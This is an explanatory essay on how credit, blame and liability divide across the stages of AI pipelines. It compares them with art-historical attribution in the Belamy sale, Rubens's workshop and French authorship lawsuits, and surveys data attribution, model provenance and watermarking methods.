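# Credit and Responsibility for the Outputs of Layered AI Pipelines

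## Who contributes to an AI output

A picture or text from an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually comes out of a pipeline, a sequence of stages often carried out by different parties. Some people made the works that serve as training data. Others collected those works, built a general model from them, adapted the model, offered it to the public, or typed the request for a particular output. If the output wins a prize or sells, people ask which of these parties deserves the credit, and if it injures someone, they ask who is to blame and who must pay. Art historians and copyright lawyers have long had to decide who made a work that many people worked on, and courts and philosophers have their own rules for harms that many people helped cause.

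### The portrait of Edmond de Belamy

On 25 October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a print on canvas of a blurred, imaginary French gentleman. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, generated the image. Artnet News reported in *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500* that the estimate was $7,000 to $10,000 and the winning bid, or hammer price, was $350,000. The buyer's premium, the auction house's fee, brought the total to $432,500.

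Painters made the oldest contribution. In the Christie's article *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, one of the three members of the Paris collective Obvious, said the group had used 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. The files came from WikiArt, a website that collects images of artworks.

Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher, devised the underlying method, the generative adversarial network or GAN, in 2014. It pairs two neural networks. A generator turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture *G(z)*. A discriminator takes any picture *x* and returns *D(x)*, an estimate of the probability that the picture is a real one from the collection. Training adjusts both networks on a single formula:

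$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

E is an average, taken over real pictures in the first term and over random lists in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total, which makes it better at telling real pictures from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower the total, so that the discriminator scores its pictures as real. Obvious put this formula at the bottom right of the canvas, where a painter would sign.

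Early GANs were unstable in training and often produced nonsense. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a class of networks whose design rules made training stable in most settings. Chintala put working code online, and Robbie Barrat, a teenage artist and programmer, then modified it for paintings. He doubled the width and height of the output to 128 pixels, added a script that downloads files in bulk from WikiArt, and published several ready-to-use networks. In a copy of the project's instructions, he asks users for credit and forbids them to sell the outputs of those networks. These terms are undated, so he may have added them after Obvious's download.

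Obvious's own contribution is partly disputed. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey (2018), for *The Truth Behind Christie's $432K AI Art Sale*, that the group used Barrat's scraper, removed unsuitable paintings, trained its own network with Chintala's code, enlarged the results with other software and chose what to print. Mario Klingemann, a German artist who works with neural networks, credited Barrat with two thirds of the work, on the understanding that Obvious had only run a network Barrat had already trained. The artist Tom White ran Barrat's network and got pictures almost exactly like the portrait. This does not settle who trained the network Obvious used, because two networks of nearly the same design, trained on the same WikiArt portraits, would give similar pictures whoever trained them. Klingemann's estimate also varied. *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's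 Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018) quotes him putting Barrat's share at "probably 90%".

Only Obvious and Christie's received money from the sale. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), who ran experiments on how the public would divide the credit, write in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that all $432,500 went to Obvious and none to Barrat or the researchers. They are right about Barrat and the researchers, but the $432,500 included a premium that Christie's kept as its fee, so Obvious received at most $350,000.

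Christie's listed no artist for the portrait, named Obvious as its publisher, and described the work as "not the product of a human mind". Barrat objected to this kind of description. He pointed out to Bailey (2018), in *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think*, that humans chose the data, designed the network, trained it and selected among the outputs. Obvious publicly thanked Goodfellow and Barrat after the sale, and Caselles-Dupré said the group's early slogan, that creativity is not only for humans, was a big mistake.

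Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art in early 2025 and reported a total of $728,784 (*Augmented Intelligence*, 2025). The objectors had once been a small circle of people who wrote the code, but by then more than 6,000 artists had signed a protest, according to Herrington's *Creative progress or mass theft?* (2025).

### A present-day pipeline, stage by stage

Barrat's list has four steps. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a law-review article on copyright by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, divides the making of a present-day output into eight stages: creating works, converting them into data, collecting a dataset, training a base model, fine-tuning it, releasing or deploying it, generating the output, and aligning the model.

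Data creators are the people whose texts, pictures and other works end up in training data. They usually decide only what the work itself is like. Most did not have machine learning in mind when they made their work, and Lee and colleagues count them as part of the chain whether or not they want to be. The creator may produce the digital file, as with a digital photograph, or a museum or website may digitize the work, as with an oil painting. Whoever puts the file online can rarely tell who will download it.

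A dataset maker takes in such files and decides what to collect, what to filter out and how to arrange the rest. The non-profit LAION, for example, compiled and published a list of web addresses, from which the trainers of the image model Stable Diffusion fetched pictures. A dataset maker knows that others will train models on the collection, but may not know which models or what the collection contains. Two earlier standard research datasets held 60,000 images each, few enough for people to check by hand. LAION-5B holds billions of items, and at that scale records of each item's origin are often missing.

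The base developer chooses a dataset, a network design and a training algorithm, and pays for the computing. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The training algorithm starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. In the diffusion method, which many image models use, the examples are pictures with random noise added, and the error measures how badly the network estimates that noise. Training the text model BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months on 384 processors, and the computing cost an estimated $2–5 million.

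In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer of a base model cannot know as much about later uses as the maker of a system for one task, such as scoring loan applications. They note that base developers may not know how others will fine-tune the model or for what purpose, and that many eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee. They do not think this excuses base developers, who keep control over the systems they release and on whom everyone downstream depends.

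Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, normally on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The fine-tuner chooses those examples and so tends to know the intended use. Different parties can fine-tune a model in turn. A group called LMSYS Org fine-tuned Llama, a model that Meta had released, on conversations that users had shared from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and then released the result for others to fine-tune again. Lee and colleagues stress that the parties may want different things. For example, a base developer may train a model not to reproduce copyrighted works, and a fine-tuner may undo that training.

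Fine-tuners of image models often distribute only their changes, as a small file of add-on weights. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights unchanged. For a grid of weights *W* in the base model, the fine-tuner trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, and the software uses *W + BA* in place of *W*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, *B* is 1,000 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 1,000, the add-on holds 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in *W*. Such a file can be enough to add one person's face or one illustrator's style, but it is useless without the base model. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly take a fine-tuned model apart to find out who is responsible for which aspect of its behaviour. Add-on weights are a partial exception, since anyone who has both files can remove the add-on and run the same request again. The comparison shows what difference the add-on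 made to that base model, but not how much of the picture to attribute to each.

The deployer takes a finished model and decides who may use it and on what terms. Releasing the weights for download gives up most of that control. Meta at first supplied Llama only on request, but the weights soon leaked onto 4chan. A deployer that hosts the model on its own machines can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions added to every user's request, and install filters that block certain requests or results. Neither measure changes the weights. The host can also record requests and so learn how people actually use the model, which the base developer could only guess.

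The next contributor is the prompter, whose request produces a particular output. That output depends on the system, the wording of the prompt and chance. A diffusion image model starts from random noise, which the software computes from a number called the random seed. The same model, settings, prompt and seed will normally give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Many services return four candidates at a time, and the prompter chooses among them. Obvious had no prompt to write, because a standard DCGAN takes 100 random numbers as input, not words, so its work at this stage was mostly selection. The prompter knows best what the output is for, but often knows nothing about the model's training data.

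Some users play a much more active part in producing an output than others. GenLaw, a research organisation that published a short version of the article, describes three possible relations between user and system. The user may direct a passive system, as a customer uses a web host. The system may do the work, while the user is like someone who unknowingly buys a pirated book. Or the two may be partners, like a patron and the painter they commission. Which description fits depends on the prompt, the system's design and how the deployer markets it.

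Alignment, the eighth stage, can come before or after deployment. People rate outputs, for instance with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of output they prefer. Prompters who rate outputs therefore help shape what later prompters get. Outputs can also become training data for the next model, so the stages do not follow a strict order.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and found that many hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. When different firms hold the roles, they tend not to share what they know, probably because of commercial confidentiality, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). It proposes allocating responsibility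 by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A party can have some of these without the others. A painter whose work is used to train an image model contributes without knowledge or control, while a deployer may be the last party able to stop a picture it did nothing to shape.

### Contribution, credit, blame and liability

Something contributes causally to a result simply by making a difference to it. Lawyers commonly ask whether it was a but-for cause, meaning that the result would not have happened without it. The answer depends on how one describes the result. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that Obvious would have found a way to make its portraits without Barrat's code. If so, Barrat's scraper was not a but-for cause of Obvious making an AI portrait, but it may well have been a but-for cause of this portrait, with this particular face.

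Credit is recognition or reward for a contribution to something good. A contributor can receive recognition without reward, as Barrat did when Obvious thanked him after the sale but gave him no money.

Blame is moral criticism for contributing to something bad, and it depends on more than causation. Suppose someone lends a car to a friend who then crashes it. The lender deserves some blame if the friend was visibly drunk when borrowing the car, but none if the friend was sober then and started drinking an hour later. The lender's causal contribution is the same in both cases.

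Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. A person who did nothing wrong can be liable. In many legal systems, for example, an employer must pay when a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian on the job. People can also blame someone who is not liable. Many AI artists were angry with Obvious, but Dobush thought Barrat was unlikely to have any legal claim to the proceeds, because he had released the code under an open-source licence.

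### The false photograph

These notions can be applied to an invented case of harm. A dataset maker scrapes press photographs from the web, and a base developer trains an image model on them. A fine-tuner adapts the model to a local politician's face, and a deployer hosts the adapted model without a filter. A prompter asks for a picture of the politician taking a bribe, which never happened, and publishes the result. The published image also closely copies one photographer's picture from the dataset.

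The image harmed two people in different ways. The politician's likeness came from the fine-tuner's examples, and the bribe came from the prompt. The photographer's composition came from the dataset and the base model, and the prompter may never have seen the original. As a data creator, the photographer both contributed to the false picture and was harmed by it. The deployer added nothing visible to the image. A filter on requests naming the politician might have stopped it, but filters that look for copies of training pictures are imperfect, as Lee and colleagues note. Several facts that bear on blame remain unknown, including why the fine-tuner wanted the face, since a satirist and someone planning a smear could have run the same training on the same pictures.

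## Evidence of origin: how paintings and AI outputs are traced to their makers

Nobody could tell from *Edmond de Belamy* alone who had trained the network behind it. Art historians face a similar problem whenever a painter employed assistants who worked in the master's style. An attribution is their judgement about who made a work. The evidence they use has rough counterparts in machine learning, and researchers have measured how well some of those counterparts work.

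### How art historians attribute a painting

Several kinds of evidence can help identify who painted an unsigned picture. One is style, the way the painter drew and handled the brush. The wood, canvas and pigments help to date the work, and its layers, from the first ground to the last touches, show how the painter built it up. Inventories and sale catalogues record its provenance, or who owned it.

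Connoisseurship is the practice of comparing a picture with works that experts already accept as an artist's own. *Modi Operandi in Rubens's Workshop* (Schmiedlechner, 2021) describes two ways of doing it. Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century physician and politician, compared small details such as ears and hands, which he thought each master shaped in a habitual way. Other people can check such comparisons. Max Friedländer and Abraham Bredius trusted a trained eye, and Bredius wrote that a few seconds in front of one picture had convinced him it was a Rembrandt.

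Both approaches depend on the accepted works, so one wrongly accepted work can lead to further misattributions. The forger Han van Meegeren passed off one of his own paintings as a Vermeer. It did not look much like Vermeer's known pictures, and experts including Bredius took it for a rare early work. It then counted as evidence of what early Vermeers looked like. Van Meegeren eventually confessed, and tests on his forgeries found phenol-formaldehyde, a synthetic resin unknown in Vermeer's century.

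Laboratory tests are best at ruling a painter out. Experts sometimes attributed a picture of the seven deadly sins to Hieronymus Bosch, who died in 1516, until a study of the tree rings in its panel suggested a date of about 1530. Such tests can seldom distinguish a master's work from that of his assistants, because they used the same materials in the same years.

### Two pictures from Rubens's workshop

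*The Hands of Rubens* (Büttner, 2017) discusses several pictures from Peter Paul Rubens's workshop. The Dresden picture gallery owns two versions of the *Drunken Hercules*, one on a wooden panel and one on canvas. Until the early twentieth century, experts preferred the canvas and considered the panel an inferior work by Jacob Jordaens. In 1924 the panel went to the former royal family of Saxony as part of a property settlement. Two years later, the art historian Erwin Hensler argued that the panel was the original and the canvas a workshop version. The museum took the panel back and gave the family five other paintings.

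The evidence for attributing the panel to Rubens varies in strength. The inventory of his estate lists a drunken Hercules "vppon bord", meaning on wood. This shows that he owned such a panel when he died, but not that he painted every part of it. The layers of the Dresden panel follow his workshop's usual sequence, which places the picture in the workshop but cannot identify who painted it. The strongest stylistic argument is that the panel has thin, sketchy passages beside densely painted flesh, as Rubens's own sketches do, while the canvas has an even finish throughout. Earlier viewers may have preferred the canvas for that even finish, so the same difference may have led people to opposite conclusions.

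Provenance misled people too. Scholars now date both versions to 1613–1615, after Rubens returned from Italy, but the canvas seemed to date from his years at the Mantuan court because it came from Mantua. A jug and a basket on the panel are painted so carefully that they may be an assistant's work, since a busy master would not spend that much time on them. Büttner calls this argument plausible but unprovable.

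*The Homage to Ceres*, which shows a statue of the goddess in a niche, survives in eight panel versions of nearly the same size. The two best are in the Hermitage in St Petersburg and a Swiss private collection. Both are on wood and have the open brushwork and uneven density that people associate with Rubens, so the tests that favoured one *Hercules* can't separate them. Büttner instead relies on a small gap in the Swiss version. In the Hermitage version, the painter built up the architecture in wet paint, and its mouldings continue into a patterned border along the wall. The Swiss version lacks the right-hand part of that border, which a copyist could easily forget but a painter constructing the wall would be unlikely to leave out. The Hermitage painter might conceivably have copied the Swiss version and filled in the gap, but the way the Hermitage architecture developed during painting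 makes that less likely.

The omission is good evidence of which version came first but poor evidence of who painted the second. Büttner asks whether Rubens could have repeated his own composition and made the slip himself. The only argument against this is the one about how busy he was.

### The auction scale

Auction houses reduce such findings to a few fixed phrases. In its *New York Conditions of Sale* (2026), Christie's defines them as follows.

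| Heading | Christie's definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's name alone ("by") | "a work by the artist" | Highest confidence |
| Attributed to | "probably a work by the artist in whole or in part" | Lower confidence, same artist |
| Studio of | "executed in the studio or workshop of the artist, possibly under his supervision" | A different maker, in the artist's workshop |
| Circle of | "a work of the period of the artist and showing his influence" | A contemporary under the artist's influence |
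| Follower of | "executed in the artist's style but not necessarily by a pupil" | An imitator, perhaps with no personal link |
| Manner of | "executed in the artist's style but of a later date" | A later imitator |
| After | "a copy (of any date) of a work of the artist" | A copyist |

The list combines two scales, the expert's confidence and the maker's closeness to the artist. Moving from the name alone to "attributed to" lowers the expert's confidence but keeps the same proposed maker. The later steps mostly change how close the maker was to the artist. An expert may be almost certain that the canvas *Hercules* is "studio of Rubens" and only fairly confident that another picture is by Rubens himself, yet the second gets the grander heading. The list has no phrase for "possibly studio of, possibly by a follower".

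Auction houses also define the same attribution terms differently. For "circle of", the Sotheby's *Glossary of Terms* requires a distinct though unidentified hand "closely associated with the named artist", while Christie's requires only that the work date from the artist's period and show some of the artist's influence. "Style of" means a work made after the artist's time at Sotheby's, but in Swann Galleries' *Supplemental Advice to Prospective Bidders* it means a work from about the artist's time.

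For five years, Christie's will refund the purchase price of a lot that is not authentic, but this warranty covers only the capitalised first line of the catalogue entry, and only if that line has no qualifying phrase such as "attributed to" or "studio of". Christie's describes its other statements about artist, period and provenance as opinion. It also refuses a refund if the heading matched accepted expert opinion on the day of the sale, or if the error can be shown only by a scientific test that was unavailable at the time. A buyer who acquired the canvas *Hercules* as a Rubens in 1925 on these terms could not have used Hensler's article to get a refund.

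### Tracing an output to its training data

The counterpart of comparing brushwork is to ask which training examples shaped an output. Researchers usually define the answer by removal: take out one example, train the model again and measure what changes. That needs a separate training run for every example, so they estimate the change instead. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which came from statistics:

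$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here θ* is the list of the model's final weights, *L(z)* is its error on the training example *z*, and *L(q)* is its error on the output in question. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast the error changes as each weight changes. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. The last term in the formula measures how strongly *z* pulled on the weights, the middle term converts that pull into how far the weights would move if *z* were removed, and the first term converts that movement into a change in error on *q*. With *n* training examples, removing *z* should raise the error on *q* by about *I/n*.

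A model with a single weight shows how rough the formula's estimate can be. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the weight by 6/4, to 2.5, but retraining without the 10 gives 2.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so practical methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks rarely reach one.

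To measure a method's accuracy, researchers remove random groups of training examples, retrain on the rest, and check whether the method predicted how the resulting errors would rank. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaced the Hessian shortcut with an exact calculation that works backwards through every step of training. With 1% of a small image classifier's training data removed, it scored 0.96 and older methods about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance.

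These scores are very good, but they have limits that matter for credit. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%. Other tests are harsher. The GPT-2 test in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares predictions with 100 retrained models, each trained on half the text. Computing time is probably a larger obstacle. Tracing one output by the exact method takes three to five times as long as training the model. BLOOM's training took three and a half months, so if that ratio held, tracing one of its outputs would occupy the same machines for ten months or more. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. A single backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so a few well-chosen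 mixtures give estimates for all of them. The largest model tested had 92 million weights, far fewer than a commercial one.

Attribution also becomes harder when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when it appeared in fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The methods' approximations caused part of the drop, because most words in a document have nothing to do with the fact and drown out the few that do. Changing how the calculation treats words the model already predicts confidently, and counting only the highest-scoring words, raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points,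 depending on the method.

They also tested the first of these changes by retraining on a separate collection of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the retrained model's accuracy by 8% without the change and by 40% with it. Even a perfect method would struggle with repetition. If fifty documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each scores near zero even though together they taught the model that fact.

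A high score can also be misleading about why an example mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence methods identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction.

### Matching text word for word

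Another approach, which takes less computation, searches the training data for text that matches the output, without trying to establish what caused it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It looks up each stretch of a model's answer in a sorted index of 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), keeps the longest and rarest matches, and displays the documents that contain them. Tracing an average answer takes about four and a half seconds.

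Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause, since the model may have learned the phrase from a different document or put it together itself. The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name breaks the match. Both tools also need the training data, which most developers do not publish.

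### Finding a model's ancestor

A fine-tuner may not disclose which base model it started from, so researchers have developed several tests to identify it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models and calculates how likely their similarity would be if each had started from its own random numbers. The result is valid whatever data the models were trained on, so shared training data cannot be mistaken for shared ancestry. This distinction was missing from the argument over Obvious and Barrat, which a similar test might have settled if someone had adapted it to their kind of network and obtained both sets of weights. A variant of the 2025 test can also locate the related parts of two models, such as the parts of Llama 3.2-3B that Meta made by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B.

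Outsiders trying to trace a model's origin often have only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models give the same answers more often than unrelated control models do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data, since a model tends to retain recent examples better than early ones. If a suspected descendant also retains the ancestor's later examples better than its earlier ones, coincidence is unlikely. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The test requires the ancestor's training data in order, which a developer worried about copyright claims may be reluctant to share.

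Cruder evidence gives less accurate attributions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used single-token answers to assign 163 models to their families and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. That is accurate enough to suggest a model's origin, but hardly enough to assert it.

### Watermarks and signed records

Makers can also leave evidence of origin on purpose. In a common scheme for text, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then nudges the model towards the half marked green. Ordinary text contains about half green tokens. A detector that has the key counts them and computes

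$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

where *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* the total. If 130 tokens out of 200 are green, *z* is about 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. Paraphrasing replaces tokens and so weakens the signal. Image watermarks rely on slight changes to the pixels, which heavy editing can damage. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually switch off a watermark that separate software adds.

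Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file. Under the C2PA standard, maintained by a coalition of technology and media companies, the record can name the tool that made a picture and list later edits, and a cryptographic signature reveals any tampering with the record. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, so a missing record shows very little. A signed record shows which key signed the file, but not that the picture is truthful. Auction cataloguers are similarly careful about what a signature shows. Christie's writes "signed" where it thinks the artist signed the work, and "with signature" where someone else appears to have added the name.

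### A graded scale for models

A buyer or a court could use some of the auctioneers' phrases fairly well to describe a model's descent. A model trained from scratch to behave like a famous one resembles a "follower of", and a model trained on another's answers, a process called distillation, is closer to "after". But fine-tuning has no good equivalent, because a fine-tuned model contains altered weights from its parent, whereas a studio copy contains no piece of the original panel. The test collection in *Stemma* (2026) includes fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models. A merged model has two or more parents, so a heading that names only one would be wrong.

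Unlike the auction scale, a workable scale would therefore list the relation between models, such as "fine-tuned from A" or "merged from A and B", separately from the strength of the evidence for it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to supplying a measure of the evidence. Its method returns a set of possible ancestors and limits the rate of false ones. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the sets covered the true relatives 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. A one-in-100-million result means that chance is a poor explanation of the similarity, but it does not show that nearly all of the model's abilities came from the ancestor.

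### What evidence of origin cannot show about fault

Evidence of origin can clear people. If a test shows that a model does not descend from a developer's system, the developer did not help to cause the model's outputs through that system. But evidence that someone contributed to an output does not show that they did wrong. The resin in Van Meegeren's pictures showed that they were modern. His offence was selling them as old, and they would have been harmless under his own name. Sotheby's terms for Chinese furniture likewise define a forgery as "a work created with intent to deceive". Analysis of wood or varnish cannot detect that intent, though letters and sales records may.

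Comparing the false photograph with the dataset could show whose composition it copies, and an influence method might well give the photographer's picture the highest score of any training example. But assigning blame by influence would then mean blaming the photographer first, who is one of the victims, and overlooking the deployer, whose lack of a filter left no mark on the image. An investigator would have to read messages, logs and contracts to learn whether the deployer ignored warnings or what the fine-tuner wanted the face for.

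## Directing work that others carry out: workshops and studios

The letters and contracts from Rubens's workshop record who gave the orders, which examining the panels could not show. They are relevant to AI because people often compare someone who directs an AI system to a master with assistants. By that comparison, the person in charge gets the credit for the result and is responsible for it.

### How Rubens ran his workshop

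Otto Sperling, a student from Hamburg, visited Rubens's house in Antwerp and saw young painters at work on pictures that Rubens had sketched in chalk, with a blotch of colour here and there. The young painters worked them up in colour, and Rubens then finished them himself. "Thus it was all called Rubens's work", Sperling wrote. Büttner doubts that this account accurately describes the daily routine, but takes it as good evidence that Rubens presented himself as a man who supplied the ideas and left the labour to others.

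Rubens's contracts fixed how much he had to do himself. The contract for the Jesuit church in Antwerp, dated 29 March 1620, required him only to invent the compositions, which Anthony van Dyck and other pupils would paint at full size. Two years later, in the contract for the Medici Gallery in Paris, he promised to paint every human figure himself. According to a legal column on the arts-advice site Artquest (2022), Renaissance contracts often reserved faces, hands and feet for the master and let assistants paint the rest.

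Rubens was open with his buyers about using assistants. In May 1618 he told Sir Dudley Carleton, an English diplomat, that he had "according to my custom" employed a specialist to finish the landscapes. In October 1619 he told Wolfgang Wilhelm of Pfalz-Neuburg, a German prince, that he doubted whether any of his pupils could manage a subject as difficult as the *Fall of the Rebel Angels*, even from his design, and that he would have to retouch the picture well in any case. He explained to William Trumbull, another English diplomat, that a picture entirely by his own hand would be worth twice as much as one by his pupils. The lower price also covered the assistants' time, the materials and his own retouching, so the price difference does not measure Rubens's share of a workshop picture.

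A picture that Rubens had hardly painted could still count as his because he designed it, decided who was good enough to execute it, and corrected the result. No picture was complete until he had corrected it, so he could also hold back one that was not good enough. According to a family tradition published in 1808, pupils made even the preparatory oil sketches from his quick drawings, and he painted only about two hundred smaller panels entirely by himself. This is hearsay from more than a century and a half after his death. If it is right, his correction and approval mattered even more than Sperling's account suggests.

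### What a master answered for

Antwerp masters normally had to report their pupils to the painters' guild, which regulated the trade. Rubens was exempt as court painter to the archdukes who governed the region, so no official list of his pupils exists. From 1617, panel makers also had to stamp each panel with their own mark and submit it to the guild for inspection, and the guild branded sound panels with the city's arms. If a panel split, the buyer could identify its maker from the mark.

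These rules covered the people in a workshop and the wood they painted on. Rubens answered for the paintings themselves, to his buyers under the contracts and to everyone else through his reputation. Roger de Piles, an early biographer, wrote in 1699 that many pictures that passed as Rubens's were painted by his pupils and retouched by him. Most of them were badly drawn and thinly painted, and de Piles thought they had harmed Rubens's reputation. Rubens therefore took the blame for poor workshop pictures as well as the credit for good ones.

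Bad drawing and split panels harm the buyer, but blame works differently when a painting harms an outsider. Suppose one of Rubens's assistants had given a rebel angel the face of a merchant he hated. Rubens would share the blame if he recognised the merchant and let the picture leave the workshop. But if he had never seen the merchant, he could have retouched the face without noticing the insult, and most people would blame only the assistant.

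### Guino and Renoir

By the twentieth century, an assistant in France could ask a court for a share of the authorship. *Ricard Guinó, bones mans i bons advocats* (Barbarà, 2022) recounts the best-known case. In his last years, Pierre-Auguste Renoir's joints were so bad that someone had to tie the brushes to his hands. His dealer, Ambroise Vollard, wanted sculptures from him and asked the sculptor Aristide Maillol to do the manual work. Maillol declined and proposed his assistant, a young Catalan named Richard Guino, who made about thirty sculptures from Renoir's ideas between 1913 and 1918.

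The two families later disagreed about how closely Renoir had directed Guino. Guino's family said that Renoir handed over a sketch with a few precise instructions, and that Guino then worked alone in the basement or garden while Renoir painted on the ground floor. Renoir's family said that he followed the work from his wheelchair and pointed out corrections with a stick.

In 1965 Guino's son Michel sued the Renoir heirs to have his father recognised as co-author, which was easier to defend than a claim that Renoir had contributed nothing. A Paris court agreed in 1971, and on 13 November 1973 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, rejected the final appeal. Guino had died eight months earlier, so his heirs became entitled to half the income from the sculptures, starting from the date of the ruling. Museums had to relabel the works "Renoir/Guino".

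Lawyers usually cite the case for the principle that someone who keeps some creative freedom while executing another artist's idea is a co-author. Even on the Renoirs' account, Guino had to find the forms before Renoir could correct them. The critic Paul Haesaerts had made a similar point in 1947, writing that Guino was never like a musician mechanically playing a score. If the same principle had applied in Antwerp, van Dyck might have had a claim to the Jesuit church pictures, though a weaker one than Guino's, since he worked from fuller designs and Rubens's assistants were supposed to paint like Rubens.

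Not everyone who carries out an artist's work gets such a share, and some never ask for one. Barbarà mentions Marcel Salinas, a painter and lithographer who brought a similar claim against Picasso and lost. Louis Morel, who replaced Guino for Renoir's last year, never made a claim. Nor has Pere Casanovas, a Catalan craftsman who has built sculptures for Antoni Tàpies and Jaume Plensa. He says that he is often a creator but never stops being a craftsman.

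### Druet and Cattelan

Daniel Druet spent decades making wax figures of celebrities for the Musée Grévin in Paris. Noce (2022), in *Paris court rejects wax sculptor's claim he is the true creator*, reports that Druet's figure of Pope John Paul II impressed Emmanuel Perrotin, the French dealer of the Italian conceptual artist Maurizio Cattelan. Cattelan then ordered a figure of the pope from Druet. According to Perrotin's gallery, Cattelan cut the figure's legs, laid it on the floor under a meteorite and shattered a glass canopy above it. He showed the result in 1999 as *La Nona Ora*. By 2006 Druet had made eight or nine figures for Cattelan, including a kneeling Hitler for *Him*, which sold in 2016 for over $17 million. The gallery said it had paid Druet more than €141,000 in all.

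Druet wanted recognition as the sole author and compensation that reports put at between €4.5 million and €6 million. He said Cattelan had given him only "vague indications". The judges replied that the instructions were precise, sometimes down to the millimetre. There seems to have been no written agreement to settle the point.

Under Article L. 113-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code, the person under whose name a work is disclosed is presumed to be its author unless someone proves otherwise. Exhibitors had always shown these works as Cattelan's, so the presumption favoured him. Druet sued the gallery, a publisher and the Monnaie de Paris, which had exhibited the works, but not Cattelan. On 8 July 2022 the Paris court held that Druet could not overturn the presumption without making Cattelan a party, as The Art Newspaper France (2022) reported. Henderson's *Copyright Authorship in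 the Context of the Conceptual Artist's Studio* describes Cattelan as impleaded, so someone other than Druet, probably the gallery's side, did bring him into the proceedings. This did not make up for Druet's failure to sue him. The Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the result on 5 June 2024, and Paint and Painting's *Daniel Druet loses again against Maurizio Cattelan* (2024) quotes the same ground.

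The judges also observed that Cattelan alone had decided how to stage the figures. Finestre sull'Arte's *Cattelan also wins case on appeal against sculptor who made his works* lists some of these decisions, including the direction of a figure's gaze, the lighting and the broken glass. Neither side disputes that Cattelan made them, and this rules out Druet as sole author of the finished installations. Druet's lawyer said that Druet only ever claimed the wax figures. But the suit had identified the works by the installations' titles, and the court took him to be claiming the entire installations, according to USA Art News' *Maurizio Cattelan Wins His Legal Case Against His Disgruntled Fabricator*.

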